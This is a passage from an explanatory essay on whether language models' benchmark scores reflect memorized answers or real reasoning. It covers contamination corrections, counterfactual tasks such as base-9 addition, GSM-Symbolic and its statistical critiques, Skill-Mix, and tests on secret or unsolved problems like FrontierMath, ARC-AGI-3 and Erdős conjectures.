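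| Contaminated share | Accuracy on contaminated problems | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 100% | 66.8% |
| 18% | 90% | 69.0% |
| 65% | 100% | 22.3% |
| 65% | 90% | 40.9% |
| 65% | 80% | 59.4% |

If only a small share of the questions is contaminated, the correction is modest whatever one assumes about *A*, but if the share is large, the correction can give almost any answer, so the investigator has to measure *A* separately. Even a correct value of *B* describes only the uncontaminated questions, which may be harder than the others. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easy CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates than difficult ones. In that case, *B* would understate how well the model would have done on the whole test without contamination.

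### Lost evidence and missing ability

Jones copied the grandmasters' moves but might still have been good at chess. Likewise, a model that saw the test questions in training may have the ability being tested, even though its score is no longer evidence of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues' most contaminated models did lack the ability. They scored close to 100% on MATH but solved practically none of the problems when the researchers reworded them. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, by contrast, still solved two-thirds of the SWE-bench problems after Chen and colleagues disguised the code. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a Django bug in 37 steps when it could see the familiar names. With the names disguised, it arrived at the same fix but needed 217 steps, most of them spent navigating the code.

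## Tests with altered questions

Chen and colleagues' disguised SWE-bench problems are an example of a general method. An examiner takes questions that a model answers well, changes the details a stored answer would depend on, keeps the required reasoning the same, and measures how far the score falls. The score should fall almost to zero if the model looked up its answers, and should not fall at all if it worked them out.

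### The same sum in two bases

In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. Seven plus two is nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is also nine, so the same step gives 100. Anyone who can add in columns can do this once they know when to carry. A model that has stored only the base-10 sum will output 89, which is wrong because base 9 has no digit 9.

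The examiner has to choose the sums with care, because some have the same answer in base 9 and base 10. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in both, since no column reaches nine. A table of ordinary sums would therefore give the right answer to about 24% of randomly selected sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, called such questions counterfactual tasks. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who tested Qwen.) They built eleven, including the one illustrated with 27 + 62. In others, a model had to run code in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or write a program that draws a house upside down.

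A model might fail such a task because it ignored or misread the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also set an easier task under the same rule, such as naming the number that comes after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

The tests covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. The models consistently did worse under the altered rules, often much worse, though in most cases still better than chance. According to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*, GPT-4 got over 95% of its sums right in base 10 and under 20% in base 9. Adding up to sixteen worked examples to the prompt reduced the gap, but it remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16.

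Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw an object and a line at the top of the canvas, and then asked for the whole picture flipped or rotated. GPT-4 moved the line correctly, so misreading the instruction can't explain why it left a house and a penguin as they were. Its way of drawing a house seems to have worked only for upright ones.

More recent models have shown the same weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used questions whose rules contradicted familiar facts to test models trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter one, and the models tended to recite what they had learned instead of applying the new rule. These are small models, so the result doesn't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

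### Common tasks and common answers

Every model Wu and colleagues tested added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. They attribute this to the greater amount of text about bases 8 and 16, which programmers use. GPT-4 likewise gave the correct frets for guitar chords most often in the most popular of the altered tunings. When the researchers rearranged the points of the compass, swapping north and south usually reduced accuracy the least, perhaps because the vertical axis points down in some plotting software.

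A difference in difficulty can't explain this pattern, because adding in base 8 is no easier in principle than adding in base 9. The model probably does better in base 8 because base 8 is more common in its training data. It may have stored the sums, or it may have had more practice with a procedure that it can also use, less reliably, in base 9.

Other groups found similar effects within a single kind of task. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, in which models did arithmetic better with numbers that occurred more often in their training data. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites two more studies in which models did worse on rarer patterns. McCoy and colleagues had models reverse sequences of words, and Prabhakar and colleagues had them shift letters along the alphabet.

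Shifting each letter of "cat" thirteen places through the alphabet gives "png", and shifting each letter twelve places gives "omf". The steps for decoding them are the same, but people on internet forums have long used the shift of thirteen to hide spoilers, so the web contains far more examples of it. A model that can decode the shift of thirteen but not the shift of twelve has learned something narrower than a general method for shifting letters.

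A familiar answer can also affect how well a model does. Wu and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, which doesn't depend on whether the premises or the conclusion are true. The models were right more often when the premises were true, and when the correct verdict matched the model's own judgment of whether the conclusion was true. They apparently judged some conclusions by plausibility and ignored the premises.

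### New names, new numbers and an extra clause

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) altered school mathematics problems without changing any rules. The researchers replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions with variables, generated 50 versions of each question, and tested 25 models. They also made harder versions with one or two more clauses, and versions with a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

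The table shows percentages of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

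Changing the numbers in the questions affected the average score more than changing only the names, which made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had been in the training data. They also drew the much broader conclusion that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from that data.

The first column of altered questions weakly supports that. GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, lost only a tenth of a point. The largest drop in the full results, from 50.0% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b, may be a mistake, because the chat version of that model also has a score of 25.6%, even though it got only 33.0% of the original questions right. The two versions of Llama3-8b share a score in the same way.

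A model that fills in templates could cope with new numbers, so adding clauses to a question is a stricter test, though it also makes the problem harder. One original question asks for the price of a phone call whose rate drops after ten minutes. The first added clause introduces another rate cut, and the second adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. Even a careful child would make more mistakes on the last version. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster as they added clauses, but the second clause's conditional discount is also a harder step than the first clause's extra rate.

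### Twelve standard errors or two

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that changing the names and numbers in the questions caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy for nearly all the models they checked. Ivanova and colleagues disputed this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They disagreed about how to treat the score on the original questions.

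Take Phi-3.5-mini. Its scores on the 50 new sets average 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points. The standard error of that average is 3.38/√50, or 0.48 points. The original score of 88% is 5.9 points higher, which is twelve standard errors and could hardly be luck. But this treats the 88% as exact, and it comes from only 100 questions. If each question is an independent draw, its own standard error is

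√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. The gap is then about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant on Ivanova's assumptions.

They reject the assumptions, however. They argue that a true reasoner does not answer like a weighted coin, but should either solve every version of a question that differs only in the names or fail on all of them. Gemma2-9b did not do this, which is good evidence that it is not an ideal reasoner, but neither is a pupil who sometimes slips. A model's results can also vary from version to version without being any worse on average, and only a lower average on the new versions would suggest that it remembered the old ones.

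Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gave each of the 100 questions its own difficulty, shared by all 50 versions of that question. They also drew questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the result depended on which questions were used. The drop caused by the new names and numbers was statistically significant for eight models. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result among 20 models, so some of the eight drops are probably real. For the other twelve models, the drop may be too small to detect with 100 questions.

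They also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. For Maria's problem, written with the numerals 6, 12 and 5, the sum is 2.6. With 8 boxes of 48 eggs and 17 broken, it is 3.8. After they allowed for this difference, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

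Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic could not explain the drop. They checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution takes four calculations, about 96% and 93% of solutions would contain no calculation errors. Such errors would then account for about two of the eight points the model lost. Larger numbers may also hurt performance in other ways. Długosz and colleagues cite a study in which larger numbers often disrupted a model's reasoning even when a separate program did the arithmetic.

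Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt for the eight models. Two of the new formats reworded the solutions, and two had the model write a short Python program to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant in any of the four formats. This does not rule out memorization in those five, because a new format may narrow the gap either by helping with the altered questions or by disturbing the recall of stored answers to the original ones.

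### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant statements lowered accuracy far more, and sampling noise can't explain the drop. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that models turn phrases into operations without understanding what the phrases mean. Seeing eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant statement, helped most of the models in that comparison little or not at all.

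People who write math problems don't usually mention details such as the size of some kiwis unless they matter, so a model may reasonably try to use them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant statements, so the post used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. On all 945 usable questions, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added statement was truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that officials had later counted three of a basketball player's shots as two-pointers. On the 117 questions that it kept, the models lost between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

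The drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the result is better evidence about the questions than about progress since 2024. The post, however, presents it as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models.

It also depends heavily on the filter. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions, while a second model, Claude Opus, kept 36%. The two agreed poorly about which questions to keep, although the drop vanished with either filter. A language model may well label a statement ambiguous when it would mislead a language model, in which case the filter removed the hard questions along with the unfair ones. Human judges would be a better filter.

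Some of the original failures are also hard to excuse. One question asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies at given prices, and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview calculated last year's bill and answered $261.90.

### Whether people would do worse too

Base 9 is unfamiliar to most people too, so a fall in a model's score may only show that the altered task is harder. Wu and colleagues tried to choose tasks of equal difficulty but admit that this is not always possible. For example, base 11 has an extra digit to learn, and sums in base 9 have slightly more digits. The researchers suppose that people would do worse on the altered tasks under time pressure, but not with enough time to think and revise. This hypothesis is plausible and could be tested by giving people both versions.

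If M₁ and M₂ are the model's scores on the original and altered tasks, and H₁ and H₂ are the scores of a human control group, the part of the drop that difficulty for people does not explain is

(M₁ − M₂) − (H₁ − H₂)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that altering the questions lowers a model's score from 95% to 60% and people's from 98% to 85%. The model's score drops 35 points, which is 22 more than people's. Without the human scores, a critic could attribute all 35 points to memorization.

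Some alterations make a human control group more important than others. In a letter-string analogy, the solver learns that *abc* becomes *abd* and must say what *ijk* becomes. The usual answer is *ijl*. An examiner can test whether that answer comes from habit by supplying an alphabet in which *l* and *x* are swapped, so that the correct answer becomes *ijx*. People would have to keep checking the new alphabet and would make mistakes, so this test needs a human control group.

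Linguistics puzzles are easier to alter fairly. A typical puzzle gives a few sentences in a little-known language with their translations, and asks for the translation of a new one. A model that has read a grammar of the language could answer without working out the patterns from the examples. If the examiner respells the language by replacing its letters consistently, the model can no longer recognize it, but the patterns remain. Someone who never knew the language should find both versions about equally hard. But the respelled words may be split into unusual tokens, which makes the puzzle harder only for the model.

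People and the model may both do worse in base 9 because they rely on memorized base-10 sums. Most adults add by recalling facts such as seven plus two is nine, and they have not memorized such facts for base 9. A human control can therefore show that a drop in accuracy is compatible with knowing how to add, but not that the drop is unrelated to memory.

### After the alterations are published

Altered questions, like any other test questions, can end up in training data once they are on the web. Apple published the templates and the 5,000 versions with new names and numbers in 2024, so a later model's high score on them is weaker evidence against memorization than GPT-4o's was. Anyone can fill the templates with new numbers, but a model trained on the published versions could have learned the templates. Apple did not release the questions with irrelevant statements, which kept most of them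 out of training data but also means that nobody else can check whether they were fair.

Wu and colleagues can't be sure that their tasks were new to the models, even in 2023. Upside-down drawings and sums in other bases were probably already online. If the models had learned from them, performance would fall further on a rule they had never seen than it did in these tests.

Training a model on altered questions does not always help it with questions that are altered further. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, using different templates from those in the test. Its score on test questions with one extra clause rose slightly, but its score on questions with two extra clauses fell.

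### Reading a partial drop

Most of the models scored lower on the altered questions but still got some right. A pure table of base-10 sums would fail in base 9 wherever the two answers differ, while a fully general procedure for adding would work equally well in both bases. Scores in between rule out both extremes but fit more than one account of what the model does.

A model may retrieve some answers and work out others. If the 7-billion-parameter model in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* worked out every answer it still got right under the new rules, then 41.2 points of its original score came from reasoning and the other 33.6 from recall. But a single procedure with unreliable steps could also produce such a drop. If a model gets each column of a sum right 99% of the time in base 10 and 70% of the time in base 9, it will get 98% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 49% in base 9, even if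 it has stored none of the answers.

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at addition fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers grew from two digits to four. They read this as a sign of memorization, since a stored answer is as easy to recall for a long sum as for a short one. A model could have memorized the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, but it is unlikely to have seen and stored most of the 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers. The procedure with unreliable steps would produce the same pattern, with an accuracy on four-digit sums of 96% in base 10 and 24% in base 9.

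Wu and colleagues think that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum, and Hong and colleagues find signs of a similar spectrum inside models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models that did better on the usual tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too, which would be surprising if their scores on the usual tasks came only from stored answers.

The wrong answers could help separate the two accounts, as with Maria's eggs. Asked for 27 + 62 in base 9, a model that adds by columns but forgets the first carry will answer 80 instead of 89, the stored base-10 answer.

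## Tests with questions that are new to the model

An altered question is still similar to one the model may have memorized. Examiners can also ask questions that should not be in the training data in any form. These questions can be new for different reasons, and the reason affects what a model can still use to answer them.

| Why the question is new | What the model can't have stored | What it may have stored |
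|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote it after the training cutoff | This question and its answer | Similar questions from earlier years |
| The examiner keeps it secret | The same, as long as nobody leaks it | Published theorems and methods |
| A program combined its parts at random | In most cases, any text that fits the whole combination | Examples of each part |
| The model has to discover the rules by acting | The right moves, unless it has met the same game | Experience of similar games |
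| Nobody has solved it | A solution, unless experts have overlooked one | Partial results and known methods |

### Counting combinations

When a program puts questions together at random, researchers can estimate how many of them could have appeared in a model's training data. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) lists 101 language skills and 100 topics. The skills include metaphor and the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts the reader), and the topics include sewing and duelling. Each question names one topic and *k* skills, and the model has to show all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences about the topic.

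With *N* skills and *T* topics, the number of possible questions is

C(N, k) × T, where C(N, k) = N! / (k! (N − k)!)

For five skills, this comes to about 7.9 billion. A training corpus is very large too, however, so that number doesn't yet show that most of the combinations are new. Let p_s be the share of passages that show a typical skill, p_t the share that concern a typical topic, and *L* the number of passages in the corpus. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with one particular combination is

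p_s^k × p_t × L

Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and estimated these quantities for the RedPajama web corpus. They put p_s at no more than 1.44%, p_t at no more than 0.22% and *L* at no more than 50 billion. Each extra skill therefore divides the expected number of passages by about 70. The table shows what their estimates imply for the remaining 84 skills, and the percentage of questions on which two models got full marks.

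| Skills | Possible questions | Passages per question, at most | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 349,000 | 22,800 | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 9.5 million | 330 | 66% | 4% |
| 4 | 193 million | 4.7 | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.1 billion | 0.07 | 12% | 0% |
| 6 | 41 billion | 0.001 | 8% | not tested |

With up to four skills, the corpus could contain several passages that match a typical question, so a good answer might not be new. With five skills, at most 7% of the questions have a matching passage, and GPT-4 answered 12% of the questions correctly. Even if it answered every question with a match correctly, more than 40% of its correct answers combined skills and a topic that never occur together in the corpus. With six skills, that share is about 99%. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 was more than a "stochastic parrot", a phrase Bender and colleagues used for language models.

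The estimate has some weak points. Yu and colleagues checked the assumption of independence only for pairs of skills, and some skills may well cluster, for instance in speeches. They also used RedPajama as a substitute for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI had not released. If GPT-4's data were ten times larger than RedPajama, the figure for five skills would rise to about 0.7, too high to prove anything, but the figure for six would still be only 0.01. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, with spot checks by the researchers, and its score for each question was the best of three attempts. If the researchers got the scores for uncommon skills by dropping questions from their original 100, only about a third of the questions would remain at six skills, and a score of 8% would mean two or three correct answers.

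A new combination can still have familiar parts. Yu and colleagues asked for a passage about duelling that used a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a swordsman who claimed that he was as sure to win as an object is to fall, that he must be nimble because most famous duellists are, and that he could lose only on uneven ground. The web has many examples of each device, and a writer can handle them almost one at a time. The test rules out copying the whole answer, and the model still has to fit the pieces to one another and to the topic.

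Yu and colleagues found in early trials that further training on sample answers raised scores somewhat, so they published only a tenth of the test's skills and topics. A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), trained models on texts that combined up to three skills and tested them on combinations of up to five, including skills left out of that training. This design can separate the effect of practice at combining skills from the effect of familiarity with the particular skills.

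### New contests and secret problems

Competitions supply new questions every year. In July 2025, an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems that require proofs. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that fewer than 9% of human contestants do as well. Google announced the same result for a version of Gemini. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google's statement that it had given the model good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on such contests. xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%.

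The models can't have memorized solutions to problems that the contest had just published. But olympiad problems draw on a fairly stable set of techniques, and a model that has learned those techniques from earlier contests has the same advantage as a well-coached student.

Previously published material can greatly raise a model's test score. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking flawed software. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have remembered published attacks on the old flaws, or the new test may be harder. We can't tell which from the two scores alone.

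Examiners can also use problems with unpublished solutions. The First Proof project collected problems that mathematicians had met and solved in their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple of the ten problems in the first round had been open for years. In the second round, thirty referees graded 39 proofs from four AI systems without knowing their source. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that at least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

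FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI, relies on secrecy as well. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score on its hardest group, Tier 4, was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Some of the rise is probably due to corrections Epoch made to the test in June 2026. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the revision fixed 135 problems across all tiers, removed twelve, and generally raised scores. But GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 38% on the old version, the best result before the revision.

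OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and that Epoch held out the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorized the problems the company could see, they should have done better on those. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 7 of the 28 (25%) and 11 of the 20 held-out problems (55%). On the easier tiers, it did somewhat better on the problems that OpenAI had. Epoch did not consider either difference statistically significant.

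OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain Astra's score either. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, so a score of 97.6% leaves about one unsolved. If those 43 come from the earlier 48, at least 15 of the held-out problems remain, and Astra must have solved nearly all of them. This assumes that OpenAI has not gained access to more of the problems since then. Epoch also has to submit the held-out problems to OpenAI's systems to test OpenAI's models, so it relies on the company not to train on them.

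Keeping a question secret keeps it out of the training data, but the training data can still contain the mathematics needed to answer it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models are allowed to search the web during the test because the problems are not public and looking up papers is legitimate. A model may therefore solve a problem by finding the right theorem and applying it.

### Games without instructions

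In ARC-AGI-3, the model plays small turn-based games that come with no instructions. It has to try moves, watch what changes, and work out the rules and the goal. The organization ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 0.50%. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz reports that after the next round of model releases, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

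GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It was tested with the Standard harness, the program ARC Prize uses to compare all models on the same terms. With this harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. That score is not comparable with the earlier ones.

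Games without instructions can still be memorized. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so the same moves always have the same effect. A model that had seen one of them in training could win by repeating a stored list of moves. The test therefore depends on keeping its games out of training data, and ARC Prize withholds two of its three sets from the public. A developer could still have trained a model on the public games or on others like them.

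ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of actions on each level as the human baseline. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize treats this as a sign of fast learning, but a player who already knew the games would also need few actions.

The difference in scores between the harnesses is better evidence against stored moves. At the same reasoning setting, Astra's score fell from 98.6% to 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes. If it had been reciting moves for games it recognized, losing its earlier reasoning should have mattered much less. Its notes also recorded positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it invented for each game. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze, added the movements of patrolling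 guards as it learned them, and compared its predictions with what happened.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations outside games lack.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot repeat a published solution to an unsolved problem, provided that the problem really is unsolved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*. GPT-5 had found ten existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom had used "open" to mean that he knew of no solution. Weil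 deleted the post.

Finding those papers was useful, but it was literally retrieval. A search leaves a record of the papers it found. If a model had instead reproduced a forgotten proof from its training data in new notation, outsiders might have taken longer to notice that the proof was not new.

Bloom later helped check a stronger claim. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that Bloom put his name to a paper verifying the result.

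Single successes are hard to interpret because companies often announce solutions without disclosing failed attempts, cost or human help. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch, and Bloom therefore fixed a list of conjectures in advance. Bloom chose 68 from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026, picking ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours, without internet access.

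A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, but these don't count towards its score.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1: how small numbers can be if all their subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74: whether a network that is almost two-colourable can need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
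| 126: how many primes divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548: how many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571: how fast the number of links can grow while a network avoids a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Problems 74 and 126 are the two that Astra solved within the budget. Problem 126 starts with a set of *n* whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The sums of its pairs are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the primes that divide at least one of them are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of such primes grows at least as fast as log *n*. Erdős asked for a proof that it grows faster, and Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √*n*. Ignoring constant factors, the old lower bound for a set of a million numbers is about 14, and the new one is 1,000.

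Astra's four proofs of this result appear to use three different arguments, two of which give weaker bounds than √*n*. A model repeating a stored proof would be more likely to produce the same argument each time. But Adamczewski and Bloom describe their comparison of the proofs as superficial, and they think the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

The dates are also evidence against retrieval. Nobody knew a solution to any of the problems in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that no model tested by 29 October had a published training cutoff later than June. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Those solutions may enter the training data of later models, so Epoch plans to exclude problems solved before a model's cutoff from its comparisons.

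Solving such a problem is much stronger evidence than failing to solve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a general ability solves 3% of these problems, and a model that only repeats published proofs solves 0.1% because experts occasionally overlook a published proof. A solution then multiplies the odds in favour of the general ability by 30, while a failure divides them by only 1.03.

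Some failures may come from the test's format, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites the May 2026 disproof, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in computer science.

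The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but worries that the rest may contain serious errors. Mathematicians were still working through the release in November, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

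Lean can check that a proof is valid but not that it is new. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that a manuscript may establish something already known, as happened in October 2025. Lean also checks only the proof it receives, not the paper that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

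OpenAI has not published its prompts, so outsiders can't see whether they contained hints. It also hasn't listed the problems the model failed to solve, which Sutherland wants it to do. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are so specialized. A question that nobody had asked is new, but it may also be easy, and a model that picks its own questions can pick ones that suit the methods it can already use.

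The solutions to problems on Epoch's list avoid much of this difficulty. Epoch says that OpenAI released solutions to many of the 68 problems at once, and it links to the Lean proofs. Bloom had chosen the problems more than a month earlier, so OpenAI could not have picked them to suit its results.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's output for two of them, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about rotating a needle in a small space. It is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it. Until outsiders can read it, that proof provides no evidence about how the model works.

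### Findings shared with a model

Work can reach a model before it is published. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

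Claude may only have repeated the group's findings if they were in the training data or prompt of the model that made the discovery. Otherwise, it could have reached the same conclusion independently, as scientists sometimes do. The group told Claude about its work, but that doesn't show which of these happened, since a model does not normally carry information from one user's conversation to another's.

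In a similar dispute about Navier–Stokes, Infobae reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies it. Whatever the truth in either case, a search of the published literature can no longer prove that a result was new to a model, because researchers now discuss unfinished work with chatbots.

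### A known method for a new problem

A sceptic can accept that Astra had no stored solution to problem 126 and still doubt how much it contributed. It may have known thousands of published techniques and tried them until one worked. Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), treats contamination by earlier literature as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the whole solution is already in print. Further along, a model recombines known results in ways that can amount to real research.

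Adamczewski and Bloom concede much of this. They say that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to an existing method, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Astra's solutions to problems 74 and 126 use elementary methods, and its proof of problem 548, a problem from 1962, is a short counting argument. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and nobody has yet worked out how it relates to earlier research.

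The model could not have found the proof by trying techniques blindly. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are 30 plausible moves at each step, there are 30^20 possible sequences, or about 3.5 × 10^29. Lean can reject the wrong ones, but there are too many to try. The model must have had some way to tell which steps were promising. It probably learned this from other proofs, but applying it to a problem that none of them solved is generalization in the ordinary sense.

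Looking things up during the test doesn't seem to explain the successes either. Astra had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but Adamczewski and Bloom report that the same collection made no difference to accuracy on another set of open conjectures. That result doesn't rule out that papers in the model's training data helped, and a model trained on every branch of mathematics may find connections that specialists miss.

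So the sceptic no longer claims that the model retrieves its answers, only that it retrieves its methods, which most mathematicians also do most of the time. This objection is stronger for olympiad problems, many of which can be solved with a modest stock of techniques, than for a conjecture that experts who knew the standard techniques had worked on for decades.

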